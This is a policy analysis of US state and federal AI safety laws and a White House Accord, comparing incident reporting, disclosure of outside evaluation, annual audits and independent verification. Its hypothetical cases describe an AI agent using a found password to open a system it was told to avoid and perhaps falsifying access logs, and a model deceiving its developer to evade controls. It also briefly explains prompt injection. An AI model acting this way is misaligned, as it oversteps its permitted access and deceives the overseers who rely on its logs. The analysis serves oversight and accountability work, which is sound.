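In the pathogen case, a model guides someone with no laboratory training through growing and spreading a dangerous virus. The definitions concern risk, so the developer has to plan for this before it happens. In Illinois, the likely dispute is over whether the model's help is "expert-level". Each step may be simple enough for a student, but a model that can correct every mistake gives an amateur help that would otherwise take an expert. The Code avoids this dispute because its test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors.

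If the police arrest the amateur before anyone falls ill, the developer probably does not have to report the case in Illinois, because the risk has not caused harm. Under the Code, the case could be a "near miss", which may require the developer to update its safety report on the model.

In the fraud case, an agent tricks five million people out of $250 each, or $1.25 billion in total. Theft by false pretence is on the US list of crimes, and the total is above the threshold. A regulator could argue that one agent carrying out one scheme is one incident, however many victims it has. The developer could reply that each theft is separate. The regulator's argument would be weaker if thousands of unconnected criminals each ran their own copy of the agent. If a person closely supervised the agent, the crime clause would not apply. Neither defence helps the developer much under the Code, because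 its description of harmful manipulation includes deceiving large populations through personalised targeting. The Code also requires developers to consider risks to economic security.

In the chatbot case, a chatbot encourages a depressed 15-year-old to self-harm. One injury is far below the US threshold, and the chatbot has done none of the three things on the US list. A hundred similar injuries would probably count as separate incidents, so they would not be added together to reach the threshold. A European developer must consider public mental health when it lists possible risks, but may conclude that this risk is not specific to the most capable models. The Code still requires the developer to tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within 15 days of learning that its model's involvement led to serious mental or physical harm, or within 10 days if the person died. However,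 no outsider might have tested the model for this danger beforehand.

In the credentials case, an agent finds an employee's password during an internal task and uses it to open a system it was told to leave alone. This may be evidence that the model could evade control in more dangerous ways, so a careful developer would include the incident in its risk assessment. The developer may not have to report it, however, because the state laws treat loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. They set the same condition for theft of a model's weights.

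An event without injury can still count if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk, and it does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An agent's open use of the password would probably not count, but it might if the agent then falsified the access logs. These conditions help explain the doubt over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident in California.

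The July FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both loss of control and unauthorised access to weights, but it does not define "loss of control", so a single misused password may not count as one. The Code requires a developer to report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt.

### Whether the US definition is too narrow

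The California Legislature's findings call for "targeted interventions". The law is meant to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and legislators can address other harms in other legislation. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a briefing by the law firm Fisher Phillips, contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Another law firm, ZwillGen (2025), mentions separate state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

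A short list of risks also gives an examiner something definite to look for. CDT warns that there is "little agreement around key risks and how they might arise". An examiner with an open-ended mandate might concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure.

Critics object that this focus neglects harms people already suffer. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made the general argument in 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. They wanted regulators to address present harms, including the exploitation of workers, instead of hypothetical future ones. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that an AI catastrophe could also build up gradually, as many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. The single-incident condition excludes most of that process.

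The US frontier laws require no outside check for bias, child safety, job losses or slow harms. A separate chatbot law may ban certain conduct or require warnings, but it may not let an outsider examine the developer's internal tests. Leaving a harm out is easiest to justify when victims can recognise it and complain, because courts and regulators can then act. It is much harder to justify for a harm such as a slight bias across millions of hiring decisions, which no single applicant could trace to a model. Detecting that bias may take the kind of inside access that the frontier laws reserve for catastrophic risks.

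## Laws that require disclosure of outside evaluation

The weakest rules on external scrutiny require developers to disclose what outside evaluation they used, but do not require them to use any. California's rule took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### California's SB 53

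California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card, the long technical document that companies usually publish with a new model, meets this requirement if it contains this information.

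The Act does not define a third-party evaluator. It does not require the evaluator to be independent, to have any particular expertise or to see more than the public product. The report is due by the model's release, so outsiders may first read about the testing when the model is already on sale. A company can give evaluators early access without having to publish anything, because the Act does not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment.

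The framework has some force because the developer must comply with it. If a company promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model's ability to help with biological weapons, skipping the test breaks the law. This gives developers a reason to make vague promises or none. A developer can also withdraw a promise, and it has 30 days to publish the materially changed framework with a justification. The public might therefore learn of the change only after the release of a model that the laboratory would have tested.

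SB 53 also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. If a company wrote that independent experts had confirmed its safeguards, when one consultant had spent two days with the public chatbot and failed to break them, it would struggle to show that its belief was reasonable, even if it was sincere.

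Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes New York's and California's framework and transparency-report duties as identical. The two states' bans on false statements and their redaction rules also match.

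New York's wording differs slightly from California's. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail how" the developer "handles" third-party assessment, so a single vague sentence might satisfy California but not New York. A developer could still meet New York's requirement by describing in detail a policy of not hiring outside assessors.

New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement must include names, addresses, major owners and contacts. It must also include any other information the office requires, which could perhaps cover outside evaluators.

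### The least a developer can lawfully disclose

A developer that did not want outside evaluation could write in its framework that its safety staff decide, model by model, whether outside assessment would be useful, and that it has no standing commitment to use any. Its transparency report would summarise its own assessments and their results, and state in one sentence that it used no third-party evaluators. For New York, it would add a paragraph on who decides whether to use outside assessment and by what criteria.

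A developer that uses no outside evaluators is probably still complying with the law. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes SB 53 as requiring disclosure of third-party evaluators "(if any)". A regulator could argue that a developer cannot describe its approach to "using third parties" unless it uses some. But legislators in both states removed an audit clause from their bills, so it is hard to interpret the remaining text as requiring outside assessment.

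A developer that wants to appear well scrutinised could hire a consultant for two days and report that "a third-party evaluator took part in our assessment of cyber risk". The law requires disclosure of the "extent" of involvement, so the company should probably say how slight it was. But neither statute requires it to disclose the evaluator's name, the days worked, the access given or who paid.

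If the consultant found a serious weakness during an assessment that the company's framework calls for, the company would have to summarise the finding. If the company commissioned the test separately, its duty to do so is less clear, and the ban on misleading statements would be the main constraint.

Even a minimal disclosure requirement has some use, because a company that had no outside evaluation of its model must say so publicly, and customers or legislators can then ask why.

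### Two system cards from September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed more than this minimum in the autumn of 2026, though in different ways.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI cites "internal and external jailbreak testing" as evidence that users cannot easily use prompts to get around the model's safeguards.

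In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an AI agent will obey them. OpenAI writes that it ran its prompt injection evaluations "in collaboration with" Gray Swan, a company that builds automated tools for attacking AI systems. That wording leaves unclear how much of the work Gray Swan did. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model, Astra. It found that Astra would still pursue actions outside the scope of its task, according to Futurum Group's analyst note *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

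Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators. In the system card, METR (2026) states the limits of its evaluation precisely. It tested the model for 10 business days, without pay, through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model from other software).

METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was building the model. It used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment (whether it has the aims its developer intended). METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

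Anthropic reports in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) that its own measures do not show AI doubling the pace of development in a sustained way, and that external testing produced findings "consistent with this determination". It had described METR's tests in similar terms three weeks earlier, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. However, METR wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold", so its findings do not confirm that Opus 5.5 was below Anthropic's threshold.

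For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background information and material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member, and used its own tests as a supplement. Its published observations for Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) are dated 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early".

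The states' list of catastrophic events doesn't include faster AI research or prompt injection, although either could contribute to such an event. The statutes also don't require METR's details about time, payment and editing, so Anthropic could probably replace them with a line or two in its next card and still comply.

### The audit clauses that legislators removed

California first tried to require outside audits of frontier developers with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill would have required developers to assess their models' risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, "subject to third-party auditing", before release. It would also have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

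OpenAI opposed the whole bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and push engineers out of California, and that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but rejected a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". This objection concerned the evidence behind the bill as a whole rather than auditing in particular.

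Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended third-party assessment. In their final report of June 2025, they called transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare", as quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower. He presented it as a way to "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success", and the Assembly committee described it as a "light-touch approach". In July 2025 the committee proposed adding a yearly third-party audit of each developer's compliance with its own safety plan. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology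 trade groups opposed it unless amended.

The bill tracker LegiPlex still describes a version of SB 53 with annual independent audits. The California Legislature's official digest of the 5 September 2025 amendments, *SB 53*, lists safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, but not the audits. The digest gives no reason for the change.

SB 53 lost some disclosure duties along the way as well. The version before the committee in July would have required a developer to publish:

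- the results of any risk assessment by an outsider under contract to it
- how long the outsider had access before release, and how much
- whether the outsider was independent
- any limits on the assessment, or on what the outsider could tell the public or officials.

The safety plan would also have had to state how far outsiders could reproduce the company's assessments. The final law replaced the listed duties with the single phrase about the "extent" of involvement. For a law that relies on disclosure, losing these duties may matter more than losing an audit that would not have begun until 2030. The July text would have required disclosure of much of what METR chose to reveal about its work on Opus 5.5.

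In New York, the RAISE bill as introduced would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors to verify compliance and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that removed the audit requirement, with the stated aim of bringing the law closer to California's SB 53 (JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*). California had dropped its own audit requirement a few months earlier.

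The only reason given that was specific to audits was the shortage of auditors, and the California committee cited it as grounds for delaying audits, not for omitting them. Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement with a one-year delay, and New York legislators have proposed adding outside verification to their law.

### Trust but verify

The November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues makes the best case for starting with disclosure. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence legislators need for later laws. If companies publish how they assess risk, governments can compare their methods before making any of them compulsory.

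Disclosure gives outsiders material to analyze. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, but did not test the models.

Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "should not be the final chapter" and that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for the California office that receives developers' incident reports.

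Critics of this approach reply that companies still evaluate themselves. SB 53 provides no routine check of a transparency report's accuracy, so much of the verification falls to evaluators whom the company chooses and who work on its terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, the review appeared on 20 October, four weeks after Anthropic had cited the same risk report in releasing Opus 5.5.

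Better access helps the evaluator more than it helps the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared far more internal information, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

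The company's control matters most when a result is close to a threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the speed-up of AI research at Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, having decided that the model did not cross the relevant threshold in its own policy, though Mowshowitz thinks it did. Under both state laws, the developer defines its thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them, and neither law requires Anthropic to respond to an outsider who disagrees.

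## Annual audits of compliance

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires someone outside the company to check what a developer discloses. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to determine whether it followed its own framework and met several related duties. Bills in Congress and in New York would introduce similar audits, and six companies have told the White House they will hire outside auditors voluntarily.

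### When the Illinois audit begins

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's Act requires annual audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and must hire an auditor from 1 April. It must have a framework from 1 January, because that requirement has no grace period.

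The developer must "annually retain" an auditor. If that means having one under contract on 1 January 2028, and the audit takes four months, the first report would arrive around 1 May 2028. But a developer could read "annually" as "at some point in each year", hire its auditor on 31 December 2028, and receive the report at the end of April 2029. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy.

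The earliest date for a required report is 1 January 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer can face a penalty if it fails to "have a third party perform" the audit, so hiring an auditor who never reports would probably break the law. It is unclear when the breach would occur.

The duty to have a framework and comply with it also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that day could confirm that the framework existed but not whether the developer had followed it. The Act doesn't delay the duties on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements in the same way, and it doesn't specify which period an audit covers, so the first auditor could perhaps examine compliance with those duties in 2027.

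### What the auditor checks

The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. The auditor therefore has to ask whether the developer:

- published a framework on the ten topics that the Act lists, and followed it
- reviewed the framework within the year, and published any material change with a justification within 30 days
- published a transparency report by the release of each new model, with the required summaries
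- sent the state its summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use on schedule
- avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about its compliance with the framework
- had lawful grounds for what it redacted.

From the second year, the auditor can also check whether the developer published the previous audit report on time, since that duty is in Section 10 too.

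The audit created by Section 10(d) doesn't cover incident reporting. The duty to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in Section 15, and the protections for whistleblowers are in Section 20. Section 17 seems to imply that the audit does cover incident reporting, because it lets developers follow a federal law instead of the Illinois Act if, among other conditions, the federal law requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least equivalent to the Act's own.

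A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor can check whether staff followed that procedure. If the framework also commits the developer to notifying the state on time, a late notification violates both the framework and Section 15, and the auditor can report it.

To check compliance with the ban on misleading statements, the auditor may have to examine the substance of a developer's safety work. For example, if a company announces that its new model gives amateurs no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor has to look at the evidence for that claim. Because statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, the auditor would also look at what the company knew at the time.

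### What the report must contain

The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The Act does not define this phrase, which presumably allows for small lapses, such as a transparency report that omits one of a model's supported languages. The auditor can also give a qualified answer, since the Act requires a description rather than a pass or fail.

The report must describe and explain any "material deviations" and give the rationale for them. The Act doesn't define "material". Accountants generally call an error material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. An auditor could borrow that test and ask whether a lapse would matter to a regulator or a customer who relied on the framework.

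The auditor may recommend improvements, which the Act describes as improvements to the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". That description covers a recommendation to stop staff from skipping a test, but not one to use a harder test.

The report must also include a detailed assessment of internal controls, the procedures by which a company makes sure its staff follow its rules. This part must cover whether the company has designated senior people to carry out the requirements and given them the power to do so. An auditor could find that a company kept every promise in 2028 and still report that its head of safety has no authority to delay a release.

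The report must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them, the methods, and the nature of the information reviewed, so that readers can judge the audit itself. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The Act's rules on auditor independence and competence include a ban on financial interests between auditor and developer.

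The attorney general can still seek penalties against a developer whose audit finds substantial compliance, because the penalty clause omits the word "substantially" and covers any failure to comply with the framework.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons "before any internal use", and to add a filter before anyone uses a model that scores 60% or more. Staff start using a new model on 6 March 2028. The test finishes on 27 March, three weeks late, and the model scores 35%. The developer releases the model on 15 May and hires an auditor in September.

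The auditor would ask for every version of the framework in force that year, the logs of when each employee first used the model, the raw test results, and the record of who approved internal use. It would also want proof of which version the testers examined, because a test of an earlier version might not satisfy the developer's promise. The transparency report and the summaries sent to the state would show what the developer told others about the test.

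The auditor may have to choose which commitments to check. If a framework contains 40 commitments and applies to six models, the auditor has 240 items to verify. A random sample of 60 would have only a 25% chance of including the late test. It would be much better at detecting repeated violations. If the developer had failed on 12 of the 240 items, the chance of missing all of them would be about 3%. A sensible auditor would check the most dangerous capabilities first rather than rely on chance.

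The auditor finds from the logs that 41 employees used the model before the test was complete. The developer might object that some of them were preparing the test, which requires using the model. The auditor would then have to decide what "internal use" means in the framework. If most of the 41 were using the model to write ordinary software, the objection does not apply to them.

There is a good case for calling the deviation material. The developer might also argue that it was immaterial because the model scored far below the threshold, but nobody knew the score on 6 March. If it had been 70%, staff would have had an unfiltered model for three weeks that the developer itself considered dangerous, and the promise was meant to prevent that.

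**What the auditor writes.** The finding might read:

> The framework requires a biological-weapons test before any internal use of a new model. Employees began using the model on 6 March 2028, but the test did not finish until 27 March. The developer attributes the delay to the late arrival of outside biologists. A research director allowed use to begin without recording an exception. This is a material deviation. The developer should block staff access to new models until the testing team confirms that the test is complete.

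The auditor could still conclude that, with this exception, the developer substantially complied with Section 10. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the transparency report had stated that the test came before internal use. Such a statement could be materially false, which would be a separate and arguably worse breach.

If the auditor delivers its report on 1 December, the developer must publish a redacted copy by 31 December, almost ten months after the lapse and more than seven months after the model went on sale. The audit comes too late to affect this model, though it can change how the developer handles its next one.

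Suppose the test consisted of multiple-choice questions from standard textbooks. A low score would reveal little about whether the model can help an amateur correct mistakes in a laboratory, which may be the greater danger. The auditor would still report that the developer ran the promised test three weeks late and that the score was below the threshold, but would not be required to report that the test was poor.

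The Act doesn't forbid an auditor from adding such a remark, but the developer would have no duty to respond. A weak test can become a compliance matter indirectly in two ways. If the framework commits the developer to a published testing standard, a test that falls short of it is a deviation. If the developer announces that the result rules out serious danger, the auditor can ask whether that statement is misleading.

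The developer could also have avoided the finding by changing its plan. If it had replaced "before any internal use" with "before release" on 3 March, it would have had until 2 April to publish the change and a justification. On a literal reading, staff could then have started using the model on 6 March without breaking the framework. An auditor would at least see the dates and could ask whether the justification was genuine.

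### The federal and New York versions

The July FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a similar annual audit of large frontier developers, with almost the same report contents as in Illinois. The main difference is that the auditor would check only whether the developer complied with its framework. The audit would not cover transparency reports, internal-use summaries or public statements, which the bill regulates elsewhere. In the example, an auditor under the bill would report the late test but would not have to check whether the developer had described its timing truthfully.

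Under the bill's July text, the framework and the first audit would both be due one year after enactment. A developer could therefore publish its framework and hire its auditor on the same day, and the auditor could have as little to examine as in an early Illinois audit. Separately from the audit, the bill would have licensed examiners judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate.

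Two New York bills with matching text, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), would add outside verification to the RAISE Act by requiring each large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier" every year. Senator Gounardes introduced the Senate bill in May, and the Assembly bill followed in July. Because New York's framework duty begins in January 2027, the verifiers would probably have a record to examine from the start.

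The verifier would report on compliance with the framework and on "any instances of noncompliance", whether or not they are material. It would check whether the developer's redactions were lawful. It would also compare its findings with what the developer had told the public, the state and other government bodies about catastrophic risk, and identify where the framework needs more clarity and detail for someone to judge compliance. In the example, the verifier would have to report the late test even if it considered the lapse trivial, and could point out that the framework never defines "internal use".

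| | Illinois | July FRONTIER Act | New York bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the audit | All of Section 10 | Framework only | Framework, redactions and statements on catastrophic risk |
| Lapses the report must describe | Material deviations | Material deviations | Any noncompliance |
| Comment on unclear parts of the framework | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
| False claim that the test was on time | Within the audit | Outside the audit | Within the audit |
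| Weak test | No duty to comment | No duty to comment | No duty to comment |

The New York bills would initially let developers choose their own verifiers, subject to a ban on financial stakes, but would require verifiers to be state-accredited from 2029. The state office would have to set the minimum contents of verifiers' reports by July 2028. Illinois gives no agency a similar power to specify the details of its audit.

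### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Later official statements list SpaceX, xAI's owner, instead. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page document has four layers:

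1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three and receives their reports.

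The companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The Accord is broader than the state laws in this respect. For example, its controls should catch an agent's misuse of an employee's password, even if nobody is hurt.

It is less clear whether the auditors will check a company's procedures, test a model's behaviour or monitor safety over time. In Mascellino's account, they assess the controls. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes them as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Under the White House's December statement, as Reuters reported it in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company hires an auditor "to monitor model safety".

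Even the narrowest version is ambiguous, because a control "working" can mean that it operates as the company designed it, which an audit can establish, or that it keeps the risk low, which calls for an assessment. For example, a monitoring system might scan every action an agent takes, as designed, and still miss most attempts to misuse passwords. Each company's contract with its auditor will probably determine which meaning applies.

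The September document gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists several that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

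The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired early can prepare while the company finishes its standards, and may notice gaps in them. But an auditor that helps write the standards would later be checking its own work. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Neither Stan, on 6 December, nor The Jerusalem Post, on 4 December, names an auditor that any of the six companies has hired. Some of the companies may already work with a suitable reviewer. Anthropic could perhaps count METR, which already reviews its risk reports, because the Accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. However, the December statement mentions only an auditor.

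The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that hires no outside auditor, or hires one to examine a single minor control, would face criticism but no penalty under the Accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour, because the Accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave those terms undefined. The Accord may still matter because, if the companies meet its deadline, outside auditors will be at work a year before Illinois requires them.

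### Whether a vague plan makes the audit worthless

The main objection to compliance audits is that developers write the plans they are audited against. The framework in the example promised a test "before any internal use", and the developer failed the audit. Under a framework that promised to test for biological risk "at appropriate stages of development", the developer would have received a clean report on the same facts, and might have received one even if it had run the test after release.

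Illinois does little to prevent vague promises, because a framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics. Annual audits could even strengthen a developer's incentive to avoid precise promises, since they make a broken one more likely to be discovered.

The most direct reply to the objection is that the government can set minimum requirements for frameworks. The July FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issue them within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. A rule that every framework must name its tests, state its thresholds and specify when each test takes place would close most of the easy loopholes. How well this works depends on how demanding the requirements are, which the bill leaves to the Under Secretary.

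The New York bills are less strict. The verifier would identify unclear passages, but the developer would not have to act on the comments. The verifier would also have to publish a summary of its report, and a regulator or rival could use any criticism it included. After two or three years of the same comment, the developer would find it hard to claim that the vagueness was an oversight.

Auditors' professional rules may also help. The attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which govern accountants' reports on matters other than financial statements, require suitable criteria, which must be objective and measurable, among other things. The phrase "at appropriate stages" does not meet either requirement. An auditor who followed the standards could refuse to give an opinion on that promise or state that nobody could verify it. But Illinois does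 not require auditors to be accountants, and a less scrupulous auditor might report that the developer complied.

Some of the Illinois duties don't depend on how the framework is worded. Even if the framework is vague, the auditor can check whether the developer published a transparency report by the release date and whether its public claims match its records. This makes the Illinois audit harder to evade through careful drafting than the July federal audit, which would cover only the framework.

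These replies mostly address vagueness, and do less about a plan that is precise but undemanding.

### Which auditing standards exist

The Illinois Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of the AICPA's standards for auditing financial statements. They cover how to plan an audit, gather enough evidence, document the work and report the result. An AI auditor can borrow those methods, but the standards don't cover how to check a test of a language model. The July FRONTIER Act refers instead to generally accepted auditing "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", perhaps because its drafters knew of no established standards for this work.

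Several existing standards cover part of the ground:

- **SOC 2** is an AICPA examination of a company's controls over security and, optionally, matters such as confidentiality and privacy. It could help an auditor check how a developer protects its model weights.
- **ISO/IEC 42001**, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company can obtain certification against it. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates.
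- **AIUC-1** is a certification for AI agents. Desai reports that the AICPA and AIUC, the body behind the certification, now offer it together with SOC 2 examinations, with technical tests of the agents repeated every quarter.

None of these gives an auditor a method for checking a frontier AI framework as a whole. A company could be certified for managing AI well even if it had skipped the biological-weapons test in the example.

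Auditors have no agreed rules on when a deviation from a framework is material, how many of a developer's promises they must check, or what proves that a developer ran a dangerous-capability test properly. A results file shows that someone ran a test, but not that the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model could do.

The Illinois Act also doesn't specify the level of assurance an audit must provide. Accountants distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires enough testing to support a positive opinion, from limited assurance, which rests mostly on interviews and analysis and supports only the conclusion that nothing came to light to suggest a problem. An "audit" normally means reasonable assurance, but a reader of a clean report under the Act would need to know which level it offers.

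Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods and independent reviews of their work. The New York bills would let a state office set some of these requirements. Under the Accord, the six companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, so they may write some of the standards that their own auditors apply.

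## Continuing assessment of whether safeguards are adequate

An Illinois auditor can give a clean report to a developer that ran a nearly useless biological-weapons test, as long as the developer ran it when it had promised to. The July FRONTIER Act would add a second examiner, a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), to judge whether the test was adequate. Only "very large" frontier developers would need an IVO, and they would still need the annual compliance audit.

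### What the IVO judges

Section 5 of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would have the IVO assess whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation of detected risks are adequate.

In the audit example, an IVO would consider whether multiple-choice questions from textbooks measure practical help in a laboratory at all, and whether a score of 60% is a sensible threshold for adding a filter. It would ask why a research director could let staff use the model before the test had finished. It might also check whether the filter stops someone who keeps rephrasing a request, and whether the company would notice a user piecing together a recipe over many conversations.

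The IVO's report must describe its scope, methods and materials, and any limits on the IVO's ability to do the work. It must identify any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" and recommend corrective actions. The lead assessor signs to certify that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material.

The bill does not require the IVO to test a model itself. The IVO would have access to the developer's systems, but it could base its judgement on the developer's own results unless the regulations require more.

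The IVO's job also overlaps with the auditor's. The list of things the IVO assesses does not include compliance with the framework, but the developer must later summarise "the IVO's determination" on that point. The IVO would presumably have to decide whether the developer complied, and could disagree with the auditor. Section 5 has no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

### The reporting timetable

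The duty to retain an IVO begins one year after the government first licenses an IVO with the capacity to take on the work, or 90 days after a developer becomes very large, whichever is later. If the bill had become law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have had to issue licensing rules by 28 August. If the first suitable IVO received its licence on 1 December 2027, developers would have until 1 December 2028 to retain one, and the first report could arrive as late as 1 June 2029. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so the duty would never begin if no suitable organisation applied.

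After that, the IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. The table traces a report delivered on 1 June 2029, assuming everyone takes all the time the bill allows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 15 June (day 14) | The developer describes to the IVO how it will carry out the recommendations |
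| 22 June (7 days after the reply) | The IVO gives the developer its opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 1 July (day 30) | The developer reports to the Under Secretary, enclosing the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report |
| 10 August | The IVO concludes that one of its recommendations is no longer adequate |
| 17 August (7 days later) | The IVO sends a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer |
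| 24 August | The developer replies to the IVO |
| 31 August | The IVO gives its opinion on the reply |
| 7 September (21 days after the supplemental report) | The developer sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary |
| 1 December | The next regular report is due |

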